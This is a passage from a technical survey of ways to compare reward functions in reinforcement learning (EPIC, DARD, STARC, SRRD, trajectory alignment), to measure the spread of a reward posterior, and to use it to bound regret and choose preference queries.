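Skalse and colleagues raise the more basic objection that DARD's canonical form, unlike EPIC's, is generally not a shaped version of the original reward. Its last term depends on s and s' jointly in a way that no potential function can produce. It is therefore unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies the same way as the original, and Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for DARD. Impossible transitions can also still affect the DARD distance. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a loop, where every possible transition earns zero under both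 reward functions. All policies therefore tie under both, but the DARD distance is positive.

### STARC

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between rewards for a given transition function and discount factor. They also remove S'-redistribution, which EPIC does not. Each distance in the family is defined by three choices.

- A canonicalization function c. It must be linear, c(R) must differ from R only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and c(R1) = c(R2) must hold exactly when R1 and R2 differ only in those two ways.
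- A norm n on the canonical rewards, which measures their size.
- A metric m on the standardized rewards that stays within constant factors of some norm. Any norm of the difference will do, and so will the angle between two nonzero rewards, suitably extended to the zero reward.

The standardized reward is s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)), or zero if c(R) is zero, and the distance is

d(R1, R2) = m(s(R1), s(R2))

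By the policy-ordering theorem, it is zero exactly when R1 and R2 rank all policies the same way.

The most practical canonicalization function is value-adjusted levelling. Choose any policy π, keep it fixed, and let Vπ(s) be its expected return from state s under R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S')]

where S' is the random next state. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. Shaping by Φ lowers Vπ(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping terms. In the two-action example, a π that picks at random turns every reward function into (D/2, −D/2), and a π that always takes action 2 turns it into (D, 0). The two normal forms used earlier are therefore both cases of value-adjusted levelling.

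Another option is the minimal canonicalization function, which maps each class to its smallest member under a chosen norm. For any weighted L2 norm, there is exactly one such member, the orthogonal projection of the origin onto the class. This function gives tighter regret bounds, but Skalse and colleagues found it too computationally demanding to include in their experiments. Value-adjusted levelling needs only an estimate of Vπ and samples of next states, so it is feasible wherever one can train an agent.

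For example, a single decision with three actions could have rewards (3, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 2). Levelling with a random policy subtracts the average, 5/3, from each action's reward, which leaves (4/3, 1/3, −5/3) and (4/3, −5/3, 1/3). The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 1/7. After scaling both to length 1, the distance between them is 1.31, out of a maximum of 2.

That is a large distance for two reward functions with the same best action, but STARC distances take every comparison between policies into account. Suppose policy 1 takes the first action two thirds of the time and the second action otherwise, while policy 2 always takes the third action. Both are worth 2 under the second reward function, so an agent trained on it might end up with either. Under the first reward function, policy 1 is worth 2.67 and policy 2 is worth 0.

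### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues turn this kind of loss into a standard for judging distances. Let W(R1, R2) be the largest possible value of

[J1(π1) − J1(π2)] / [max J1 − min J1]

over all pairs of policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). It is the worst loss under R1 from moving to a policy that R2 rates at least as high, as a fraction of everything at stake under R1. In the three-action example it is 2.67/3, or 0.89.

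A pseudometric d is sound if there is a constant U such that W ≤ U·d for all pairs of reward functions, so that a small distance guarantees a small loss. It is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that W ≥ L·d, so that a large distance means a large loss is possible. (Completeness also requires d = 0 if both reward functions make all policies equally good. If only R1 does, W is undefined and both inequalities hold trivially.)

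**Theorem.** Every STARC metric is sound and complete.

The distance d is sound because every policy's expected returns under the two standardized rewards differ by at most Kd, for some constant K. If R2 rates π2 at least as high as π1, then π2 can be worse than π1 under the standardized R1 by at most 2Kd. Multiplying by n(c(R1)) converts this loss to the original scale. The range max J1 − min J1 is a norm on the canonical rewards, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to constant factors, so n(c(R1)) is at most a constant times the range. Dividing by the range then shows that the loss, as a fraction of the range, is at most a constant times d.

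**Why it is complete.** As in the proof of the policy-ordering theorem, J is a linear function of how often a policy makes each transition. If two standardized rewards are a distance d apart, these linear functions point in directions that differ by an angle of at least some constant times d. One can then find two policies that R2 rates equally and R1 doesn't, and the gap under R1 grows with the angle. ∎

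**Theorem.** Any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors.

**Proof.** If d1 is complete and d2 is sound, then L1·d1 ≤ W ≤ U2·d2, so d1 ≤ (U2/L1)·d2. Exchanging their roles gives the opposite bound. If all policies tie under R1 but not under R2, use W(R2, R1) instead, since distances are symmetric. If all policies tie under both, both distances are zero. ∎

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues limits how far apart two rewards can be under one STARC metric if they are almost identical under another, but the limit depends on constants that vary with the environment and may be large. Which of two pairs of rewards is further apart can still depend on the STARC metric used, so which of two posteriors is wider could too. For anyone who has to choose a distance, the theorem is therefore weaker than Skalse and colleagues suggest when they conclude that they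 have given "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the distance between reward functions.

### Why EPIC has a bound and is still not sound

Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC's regret bound extends from optimal policies to all policy pairs with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1). But the bound scales with ‖R1‖, which can be large even when policies differ very little in expected return under R1. EPIC's canonical form keeps the part of the reward that S'-redistribution could remove. That part adds to the norm without affecting any policy's expected return in the given environment.

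Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky action that ends the task in state x or state y. R1 gives 1.1 for x and −0.9 for y, R2 gives 0.9 and −1.1, and R3 gives −0.9 and 1.1. The table gives the EPIC distances between these rewards, computed with uniform distributions over the three states and two actions and γ = 0.9. It also gives their STARC distances, computed with L2 norms and halved so that the maximum is 1.

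| Pair | EPIC | STARC if x has probability 50% | STARC if x has probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |
| R1 and R3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

If x and y are equally likely, the risky action is worth 0.1 under R1 and −0.1 under R2, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The EPIC distance between them is small because they agree on the much larger difference between x and y. As that difference grows, the EPIC distance goes to zero while W stays at 1, so no constant U can work. EPIC's own bound still holds. An agent that follows R2 loses only 0.1 under R1, which is small compared with rewards of about 1 but is all it could have gained.

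Skalse and colleagues argue that the second comparison is the one that matters, because the size of a loss is meaningless without a scale. This is right if the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. But if the designer knows what a unit of reward is worth, a guarantee that the loss is at most 0.1 units may be enough.

The other columns show EPIC's compensating advantage. If x has a 90% probability in deployment, the risky action is worth 0.9 under R1, 0.7 under R2 and −0.7 under R3. If x and y were equally likely in training, STARC distances computed in the training environment would not have revealed the conflict between R1 and R3. EPIC distances reveal it, and a single EPIC bound covers every environment.

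Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on the transition function a meaningful limitation, because one can compute the distance in the environment where the agent will act. This works if the designer can sample from that environment. If she can't, EPIC is the safer choice, but a large EPIC distance may be a false alarm. Consider two reward functions that are zero except for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the action leads to x and 0.1 if it leads to y, and the second swaps these values. Both rank policies by how often they take that action, whatever the transition probabilities, but their EPIC distance is positive. No distance could avoid false alarms in all environments. Gleave and colleagues point out that if every action leads to a random state, all policies are equally good, and the regret is zero for any two reward functions.

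### The comparison on random problems

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 pseudometrics, including regret itself, track regret. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, where each action could lead to about five states on average. They also generated random reward functions and scaled, shifted or shaped many of them. Two random rewards are almost always far apart, so the researchers moved from one to the other in 16 steps and compared the first reward with the one at each step, which gave 49,152 pairs. For each pair, they computed the regret of using one reward's optimal policy under the other, divided it by the range of returns, and averaged the result over both directions.

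The table shows how each distance correlates with this regret. "Levelling without averaging" means value-adjusted levelling without the average over next states, so it removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. The last column covers all combinations of norms that include the normalization step.

| Canonical form | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | −0.048 to 0.633 |
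| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.052 to 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.095 to 0.861 |
| Levelling without averaging | 0.782 | 0.800 | −0.044 to 0.876 |
| Value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 to 0.873 |

STARC's main advantage here is that it is hard to misuse, since even its worst combination of norms reaches 0.707. EPIC's canonical form drops from 0.778 to 0.052 when normalized with a maximum norm weighted by transition probabilities and measured with an unweighted one. This is likely because the first norm gives no weight to impossible transitions, while the second may take its value from exactly those transitions. Value-adjusted levelling avoids this by giving all next states of an action the same number. Normalization matters for every canonical form, and without it even value-adjusted levelling stays below 0.2.

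The best score, 0.876, came from a distance outside the STARC family. It uses levelling without averaging and a weighted norm that sets impossible transitions to zero. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this may have a similar effect to removing S'-redistribution.

Two features of the test favour STARC. The test measures regret in the same environment whose transition function STARC uses, whereas EPIC is meant for comparisons across environments. The random rewards also assign an independent number to every next state, which creates much of the variation that only STARC removes. A reward that depends mainly on the current state and action would have less of this variation. However, the test measures regret only between optimal policies, while STARC's guarantees cover all policies.

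Skalse and colleagues also tried value-adjusted levelling on a simulated robot arm with continuous states. The distances ranked four hand-made rewards in the expected order, but sampling error produced an estimate of about 0.9 where the true distance was zero.

### Comparing rankings directly

A later proposal skips canonicalization and compares preference orderings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, start from a person's ranking of some trajectories, or of probability distributions over trajectories, and check whether a reward function's expected returns put them in the same order. Let P be the number of pairs that both order the same way, Q the number they order in opposite ways, X the number tied only under the reward function and Y the number tied only for the person. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

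(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

which statisticians know as Kendall's tau-b. It is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

In their example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

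The coefficient can also compare two reward functions, such as two draws from a posterior, if the second function's ranking replaces the person's. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in tasks without a fixed end, no potential shaping changes it if and only if both members of each compared pair have the same distribution of start states. Even when these distributions match, S'-redistribution can change the order of two individual trajectories, so a designer who wants to ignore S'-redistribution should compare the expected returns of policies.

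The coefficient does not depend on the size of the reward difference between the actions in each pair. The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) order one of the three pairs of actions differently, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. The rewards (3, 1.01, 1) and (3, 1, 1.01) give the same coefficient, but W falls from 0.89 to about 0.01.

Muslimani and colleagues designed the coefficient to help people choose reward functions, and they tested it with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in a small grid world. The researchers ranked 12 trajectories by the task's own score, showed participants this ranking as an expert's, and asked them to pick the better of two reward functions. Participants picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficients and 93% of the time with them. In this grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200.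 To vary the behaviour, the researchers took trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. If the trajectories are too similar, the coefficient could miss a disagreement about behaviour that none of them shows, and EPIC's coverage distribution has the same limitation.

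## Spread as the average distance between posterior draws

A distance compares two reward functions, but a posterior contains many. To turn a distance d into a measure of width, we can draw two reward functions R and R' independently from the posterior and take their average distance:

pairwise spread = E[d(R, R')]

Statisticians call this Rao's quadratic entropy, after C. R. Rao, who proposed it in 1982 as a measure of diversity. If the distance between any two different classes is 1, it is the probability that two draws belong to different classes. In the earlier example with four equally likely reward functions, three had D = 1 and one had D = −1, so the pairwise spread is 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.375.

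The formula needs samples and a distance but no density, so it avoids the problems that parameters cause for entropy. Storing a weight as w, w² or ln w doesn't change the result, because the draws are still the same reward functions. Two settings of a neural network that compute the same reward function are at distance zero, so reordering the hidden units doesn't increase the spread. Neither do shaped copies, if the distance ignores shaping. The designer still has to choose the distance, just as entropy required choosing a reference measure.

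Measuring distances between learned rewards also doesn't require knowing the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest using these distances to cluster reward models trained with different methods or data, reasoning that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct.

### A shortcut for squared distances

A thousand draws form 499,500 pairs. For the squared EPIC distance, we can avoid comparing them one by one. Let z be the standardized reward, meaning the canonical reward scaled to length 1. When the coverage distribution matches the distributions in the canonical form, the EPIC distance D is half the straight-line distance between z and z', so

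D² = ¼‖z − z'‖² = ½(1 − z·z')

where z·z' is the cosine of the angle between them. The draws are independent, so the average of z·z' is the product of the averages. Writing m for the average standardized reward, we get

squared spread = E[D²] = ½(1 − ‖m‖²)

If all draws point in the same direction, m has length 1 and the squared spread is zero. If they cancel out, m is zero and the squared spread is 0.5, its maximum. The shortcut also works for STARC distances that use the L2 norm for both steps, once we halve them so that they run from 0 to 1.

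In the two-action example, standardizing leaves only the sign of D, the advantage of action 1. If action 1 is better with probability p, the average sign is 2p − 1, and the squared spread is

½(1 − (2p − 1)²) = 2p(1 − p)

This is the probability that two draws disagree about which action is better. The table shows it for a Gaussian belief about D with mean 1.

| Standard deviation of D | Probability that action 1 is better | Squared spread |
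|---|---|---|
| 10 (beliefs B and C) | 0.54 | 0.497 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 (belief A) | about 1 | about 0 |

Beliefs A and B have the same raw entropy, but their squared spreads are at opposite ends of the scale. B and C have the same squared spread, because learning u more precisely doesn't affect it. A system that stops asking questions once the squared spread falls below 0.05 would stop when the standard deviation of D is about 0.5, long before it reached belief A.

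### What the spread says about regret

In the previous section, a distance d was sound if W(R1, R2) ≤ U·d(R1, R2) for some constant U, where W(R1, R2) is the worst loss under R1 from moving to a policy with equal or higher value under R2. This bound extends to a whole posterior.

**Theorem.** Let d be sound with constant U, and suppose the true reward function is distributed according to the posterior. If an agent draws R' from the posterior and follows an optimal policy for R', its expected regret, as a fraction of the range of returns under the true reward, is at most U times the pairwise spread.

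**Proof.** Let R be the true reward. R' rates its own optimal policy at least as high as the optimal policy for R. The agent's loss, as a fraction of the range, is therefore at most W(R, R'), which is at most U·d(R, R'). Since R and R' are independent draws from the posterior, averaging both sides gives the result. (If all policies tie under R, the regret is zero.) ∎

The bound also covers the policy with the lowest expected regret fraction, because that policy does at least as well as the average policy chosen from a draw. The pairwise spread is at most the square root of the squared spread, so a designer who has only a squared spread of 0.01 knows that the pairwise spread is at most 0.1.

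In the two-action example, U is 1 and the bound is exact. An agent that acts on one draw from belief B expects to lose 0.497 of the range, and an agent that always takes action 1 expects to lose 0.46.

EPIC is not sound, but we can average its own regret bound in the same way. The expected regret, now in units of reward, is at most

16K/(1 − γ) × E[‖R‖ D(R, R')]

where the coverage constant K has to hold for the optimal policies of all draws. Draws with large rewards count for more here, so the bound depends on more than the spread.

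These are upper bounds, and the actual regret can be much lower. Suppose the rewards for three actions are (3, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 2) with equal probability. The pairwise spread is 0.33 under the halved STARC distance with a random levelling policy, but the first action is best either way, so acting on a draw causes no regret. The draws differ only in the rewards for the other two actions, which matters only if the agent might take one of them.

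The assumption that the true reward is distributed according to the posterior matters more, because a posterior concentrated on the wrong equivalence class has a spread near zero even when the agent loses a lot by acting on it.

### Two distances can rank posteriors differently

STARC metrics are equivalent only up to constant factors, so which of two posteriors is wider can depend on the metric. The example below has a single decision with three actions and two posteriors, each with two equally likely reward functions. It compares two distances that both use value-adjusted levelling and L2 norms and differ only in the levelling policy.

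| Equally likely rewards | Pairwise spread, random levelling policy | Pairwise spread, levelling policy that always takes action 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2) | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The first posterior is wider than the second under the first distance but narrower under the second distance. Worst-case loss can't show which ordering is right, because W is 1 for both pairs in both directions. The expected loss from acting on a draw is 0.5 of the range for the first posterior and 0.375 for the second, which matches the ordering under the random levelling policy. But a single example doesn't show that random levelling is better in general.

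Such disagreements are limited in size. A linear map turns one canonical form into the other, and here it stretches some directions √3 times as much as others. By a lemma in the STARC paper, the angle between two rewards under either form is then at least 1/√3 times the angle under the other. So if the average angle between draws is more than three times as large for one posterior as for another, both forms agree about which posterior is wider. For one decision with m actions, the factor is m instead of three. Small differences in spread are therefore meaningful only relative to a stated distance.

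### Balanced posteriors

Suppose one posterior puts equal probability on two opposite rewards, and another is spread evenly over all directions on a circle, as could happen with three actions. In both cases the average standardized reward is zero, so both have the maximum squared spread of 0.5.

The pairwise spread does distinguish them. For the opposite rewards it is 0.5, because two draws differ half the time, and the distance between them is then 1. On the circle, the distance between two draws separated by an angle θ is sin(θ/2), which averages 2/π, or about 0.64. For directions spread evenly over a sphere in three dimensions, the average is 0.67, and it approaches 0.71 as the number of dimensions grows. A pairwise spread of 0.5 can therefore mean complete ignorance in one problem and some knowledge in another, so it helps to compare it with the spread of the prior.

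For choosing a policy, the tie in squared spread is correct. Take any policy and add its regret under R to its regret under −R, each as a fraction of the range:

(max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J) + (J(π) − min J) / (max J − min J) = 1

If R and −R are always equally likely, every policy has an expected regret of half the range, so neither posterior gives the agent a reason to prefer one policy to another.

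The posteriors differ in how much remains to be learned. One reliable comparison can distinguish two opposite rewards, but a comparison between two policies rules out only half of the directions on the circle. The squared spread is the same for both posteriors.

### Rewards close to zero

Standardizing also discards information about how much an agent could lose. If D has mean zero, the squared spread is 0.5 whether D's standard deviation is 0.01 or 10. But an agent that acts on one draw has an expected loss of about 0.004 points in the first case and 4 points in the second.

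This can keep a system asking questions that no longer matter. Suppose a person is indifferent between the two actions, so the true D is zero. With more comparisons, the posterior for D narrows around zero, but its mean is as likely to be slightly above zero as slightly below. If the prior is broad, the probability p that action 1 is better is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so 2p(1 − p) averages about 1/3. The expected squared spread stays near 1/3 however many answers the person gives, even though the possible loss shrinks towards zero.

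STARC metrics leave a canonical reward of exactly zero at the origin, 0.5 away from every other standardized reward on the halved scale. This doesn't help with canonical rewards that are close to zero, because a tiny change can reverse their direction.

A designer who knows the unit of reward can choose a size ε below which differences don't matter, and divide each canonical reward by its norm or by ε, whichever is larger. If we measure the size of the reward by |D| and set ε to 1 point, the squared spread becomes 0.00005 for a standard deviation of 0.01 and 0.47 for a standard deviation of 10. The resulting distance is not a STARC metric, because it depends on scale, so the theorem about regret fractions doesn't apply to it. If the unit is arbitrary, there is no principled way to choose ε, but reporting the typical size of the canonical rewards next to the spread still helps readers spot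 a posterior concentrated near zero.

### From samples to a number

For a STARC distance with value-adjusted levelling and L2 norms, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior. Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other, so keep only draws far enough apart to be roughly independent.
2. Fix the environment and discount factor in which the agent will act, a levelling policy π such as random actions, and a list of transitions to use for all draws.
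3. For each draw, estimate the value function Vπ and use it to compute the canonical reward of every transition on the list.
4. Divide each canonical reward by its root mean square over the list. If this is too small to distinguish from estimation error, record zeros instead.
5. Average the results over the draws to get m. Let q be the fraction of draws that are not recorded as zeros, and ‖m‖² the mean square of m over the list. The estimate is

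squared spread ≈ N/(N − 1) × ½(q − ‖m‖²)

6. For the pairwise spread, take half the root mean square difference between two standardized rewards, and average it over many random pairs of draws.

The factor N/(N − 1) corrects for ‖m‖² including comparisons of each draw with itself. Without it, the estimate from 10 draws would be 10% too low on average. A sample of transitions can replace the full set because, as Skalse and colleagues note, the factors for the number of transitions cancel between the normalization and distance steps.

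Step 3 usually takes the most computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating value functions can take about as much computation as learning policies, which direct comparison of rewards was supposed to avoid. But if the rewards are weighted sums of features, most of this computation is unnecessary. Levelling is linear, so the designer can level each feature once and combine the results using the weights from each draw. With 20 features and 1,000 draws, she needs to estimate 20 value functions instead of 1,000.

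EPIC doesn't need value functions. In the task where a point moves along a line, Gleave and colleagues computed all the comparisons at low precision in 17 seconds.

### Errors in the estimated distances

The robot-arm experiment in the STARC paper shows how badly step 3 can go wrong. The task, Reacher, has 11 state variables and 2 action variables. Skalse and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the values of a random policy and compared the original reward with four others. Their distances run from 0 to 2.

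| Reward compared with the original | Correct distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0.90 |
| Original plus a second, less important target | Not known | 1.26 |
| Random linear function | About 1.41, if unrelated | 1.38 |
| Original multiplied by −1 | 2 | 1.71 |

They suggest that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive, but this doesn't explain why the last estimate is too small. A better explanation is that noise makes any two rewards look less related, which pulls both small and large distances towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The first estimate corresponds to a cosine of 0.60 instead of 1, and the last to a cosine of −0.46 instead of −1.

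Skalse and colleagues consider the error acceptable for ranking rewards, but it is a bigger problem for measuring a posterior. If noise reduced every cosine to 0.6 of its true value, a posterior whose draws were all equivalent would have an estimated squared spread of 0.20, out of a maximum of 0.5. The designer could not tell whether that spread came from real uncertainty or estimation error.

Missing transitions are another source of error. EPIC's canonical form averages rewards over all combinations of states and actions, but a data set usually contains only some of them. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations, but an agent that moves one square at a time in four directions can produce fewer than 400. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that the shaping terms no longer cancel when transitions are missing.

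The demonstration uses eight states, one action and a discount factor of 0.5. Every transition has a reward of 1 plus shaping, with random potentials between -20 and 20. The canonical reward should always be zero. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of one canonical reward was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with about 33% missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing. In the last case, the leftover shaping was typically several times as large as the unshaped reward of 1.

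As a remedy, they propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), with the canonical form

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S1) − R(s, A, S2) − γR(S3, A, S4) + γ²R(S1, A, S5) − γR(S2, A, S6) + γR(S3, A, S6) − γ²R(S4, A, S5)]

Here S1 follows s', S2 follows s, S3 is a starting state from the sample, and S4, S5 and S6 follow S3, S1 and S2, respectively. The last four terms cancel the potentials left by the earlier terms. Only the last two terms pair states that may not follow each other, so most of the averages use transitions that are likely to be in the data. Like EPIC, SRRD removes shaping but not S'-redistribution.

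Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the leftover shaping, assuming that few of the transitions that follow the environment's dynamics are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. This relative error is the leftover shaping divided by Z times the number of terms in the canonical form, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others. The bound on the leftover shaping itself is 8M/3 for both SRRD and DARD and 4M for EPIC, so SRRD's theoretical advantage over DARD comes entirely from having more terms.

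The experiments are better evidence for SRRD. In two tasks on 20 × 20 grids, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples of a reward with samples of a shaped copy of it, where the correct distance is zero. The shaping was one to five times as large as the reward. As they collected more transitions, SRRD approached zero fastest, usually followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring squares, fewer than 10% of the transitions were available, and EPIC did little better than comparing the rewards without removing shaping.

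They also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known agents. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and than DARD in 24. In StarCraft II combat scenarios with the game's own scores as rewards, the accuracies were 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. The gains were often smaller when the rewards were learned from behaviour.

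The designer can evaluate each draw from a posterior over reward models on any transition, so no rewards need be missing, as they can be in a data set of recorded rewards. But if the training data provide no information about impossible transitions, the draws may disagree about them as much as they did under the prior. EPIC averages over these transitions, so the spread it measures may stay large however much data the designer collects. DARD and SRRD reduce this effect, and value-adjusted levelling avoids it by using only possible transitions.

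### Using a shaped copy to measure the noise

Both papers tested a distance by comparing a reward with its own shaped copy. A designer can use the same comparison to check how much of a posterior's estimated spread is noise. She takes several draws, adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each, and repeats the full calculation for the copies, including any training of value networks. The correct distance between a draw and its copy is zero, so any distance she measures between them is error.

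The potential should be about as large as the differences in potential between the draws, because the leftover shaping grows with the size of the potential. One natural choice is the difference between the estimated value functions of two draws. A much smaller potential would make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

Suppose the average squared distance between draws and their copies is f, on the scale where the maximum is 1. If noise reduces every cosine by the same factor, that factor is 1 − 2f, and the designer can correct the estimated squared spread Ŝ:

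corrected squared spread = ½(1 − (1 − 2Ŝ)/(1 − 2f))

In the Reacher test, f is 0.20 and the factor is 0.60. To check the correction, we can apply it to the reward multiplied by −1, whose estimated cosine was −0.46. Dividing by 0.60 gives −0.76 instead of the correct −1, so the noise did not affect both comparisons equally. A designer should also compare some draws with their negatives and, if the two checks imply different factors, report the uncorrected spread together with f.

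## Spread measured by behaviour, and its use in choosing questions

A distance between reward functions counts every disagreement about how policies rank, even about policies that the agent would never follow, as with the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) above. A designer who only needs a good policy can instead work out what the agent would do under each reward function drawn from the posterior, and measure how much that behaviour varies or how much reward the agent could lose as a result.

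### Entropy over optimal policies

The simplest measure of this kind is the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of draws for which policy i is optimal. In a finite decision process this is a discrete entropy, so it doesn't depend on which parameters describe the rewards. Shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution don't affect it either, because they leave the optimal policies unchanged.

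But this entropy does not depend on how much reward a wrong choice loses. The table shows three posteriors for a choice between two actions, with the lowest expected regret any policy can achieve under each.

| Rewards for the two actions | Entropy (nats) | Lowest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally likely | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.99) or (0.99, 1), equally likely | 0.69 | 0.005 |
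| (1, 0) with probability 99%, (0, 1000) with probability 1% | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The third posterior has the lowest entropy and the highest regret. Action 1 is almost certainly better, but taking it has an expected loss of 10 points, compared with 0.99 for action 2.

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to choosing questions by how much they reveal about which policy is optimal. If all the plausible candidates have similar returns, it hardly matters which one is best. They add that tracking a distribution over all policies is generally intractable. In the environment with 32 states and 4 actions, 1,000 draws could easily have 1,000 different optimal policies. The estimated entropy would then be ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whether the true value was 20 or 40.

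Computing the entropy of the best action separately in each state avoids this problem, because each state has only a few possible outcomes. A system that can ask for demonstrations can also use these entropies to choose its questions, by asking what to do in the state where the draws disagree most. The sum over states can be misleading, though. If the only doubt is whether a person wants to drive on the left or on the right, one answer may settle all 32 states, but the sum is 32 × 0.69, or 22 nats. The sum also counts a state that the agent never visits as much as the start state, unless the designer weights states by how often the agent is likely to visit them.

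### Differences in return

Measuring uncertainty in units of return takes into account how much return a mistake would lose. One such measure, the variance of J(π) for the policy π that the agent will follow, isn't invariant to shaping, because shaping changes every policy's J by −E[Φ(s0)]. If the data don't determine Φ, this term differs between draws and so affects the variance of each policy's return, but it cancels in the difference between two policies' returns under the same draw.

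The two-action example shows how much this matters.

| Belief | Standard deviation of the return from action 1 | Standard deviation of the difference between the actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 5.0 | 10 |
| C | 5.0 | 10 |

The return from action 1 is twice as uncertain under belief A as under B, even though the agent knows which action is better under A but not under B. If the agent can also decline the task for a known reward of zero, the first column matters too, because it then measures uncertainty about the difference in return between acting and declining.

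Lindner and colleagues use differences in return to choose questions. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find an approximately optimal policy for each. These are the candidates.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in return has the highest entropy.
3. Ask the question that gives the most information about that difference.

Step 2 uses differential entropy, which depends on the unit of reward. All the differences share that unit, so changing it shifts their entropies equally and step 2 still picks the same pair. If the belief about rewards is a Gaussian process (a Gaussian distribution over functions), step 2 picks the pair whose difference has the largest variance. If the answers are also weighted sums of rewards with Gaussian noise, step 3 picks the question that leaves the smallest variance.

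The difference between two policies can have a large variance even when it is clear which policy is better. If the difference has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, its sign is almost certain, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change the choice. Step 1 mostly excludes such cases, because a policy becomes a candidate only if it is the best one for some draw. But to save computation, Lindner and colleagues sometimes update the candidates only at intervals, so a policy can stay on the list after the answers have ruled it out.

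In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot has four moves to collect food in a small grid and can ask a person to rate each of four items. Both plausible routes pass the cherry and neither passes the pear, so the robot only needs ratings for the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn all the rewards equally well would ask about all four. Lindner and colleagues report that, in simulations that included driving and robot control, their method performed similarly to or better than earlier methods with significantly fewer questions.

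### Bounds on the loss of one policy

A designer who already has a policy may want to know how badly it could do. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss of a policy π under a reward function R as

loss(π, R) = max J − J(π)

where J is the expected return under R. This is the regret of following π. Each draw from the posterior gives one loss, and together the draws give a distribution of losses. Brown and Niekum take a high quantile of this distribution, which finance calls the value at risk. A 95% value at risk of 3 means that the loss is at most 3 with a posterior probability of 95%.

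One can estimate the quantile by sorting the sampled losses and picking one far enough up the list to allow for sampling error. For example, the largest of 59 independent losses is at least as large as the true 95% quantile with about 95% probability, because the chance that all 59 fall below the quantile is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the draws come from a Markov chain and are correlated, one needs more than 59.

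In the two-action example, an agent that always takes action 1 has a 95% value at risk of zero in belief A and 15.4 points in beliefs B and C. The result depends on the chosen quantile. For example, if D has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, action 1 has a 2.3% chance of being the wrong choice, so the 95% value at risk is zero but the 99% value at risk is 0.16.

The loss is a difference in return, so shaping doesn't change it, but scaling does. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to 1. If the features can express shaping, this normalization can make the loss depend on shaping. Suppose the two weights are u and D. The weights (0, 1) and (9, 1) describe the same preference between the two actions, but dividing the second pair by its sum gives (0.9, 0.1), so the loss from taking the wrong action appears a tenth as large. Canonicalizing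 the reward before dividing avoids this.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound to choose questions, aiming to lower the value at risk of the robot's learned policy. The robot can stop asking once its policy is safe enough, even if the posterior over reward functions is still wide.

### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by looking for the worst mistake that is still plausible. They describe a robot's task by a cost, which is a weighted sum of features of its path. Let P be the best path for weights w, and let w' be another set of weights. The regret of P under w' is a ratio:

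r(w, w') = cost of P under w' / lowest possible cost under w'

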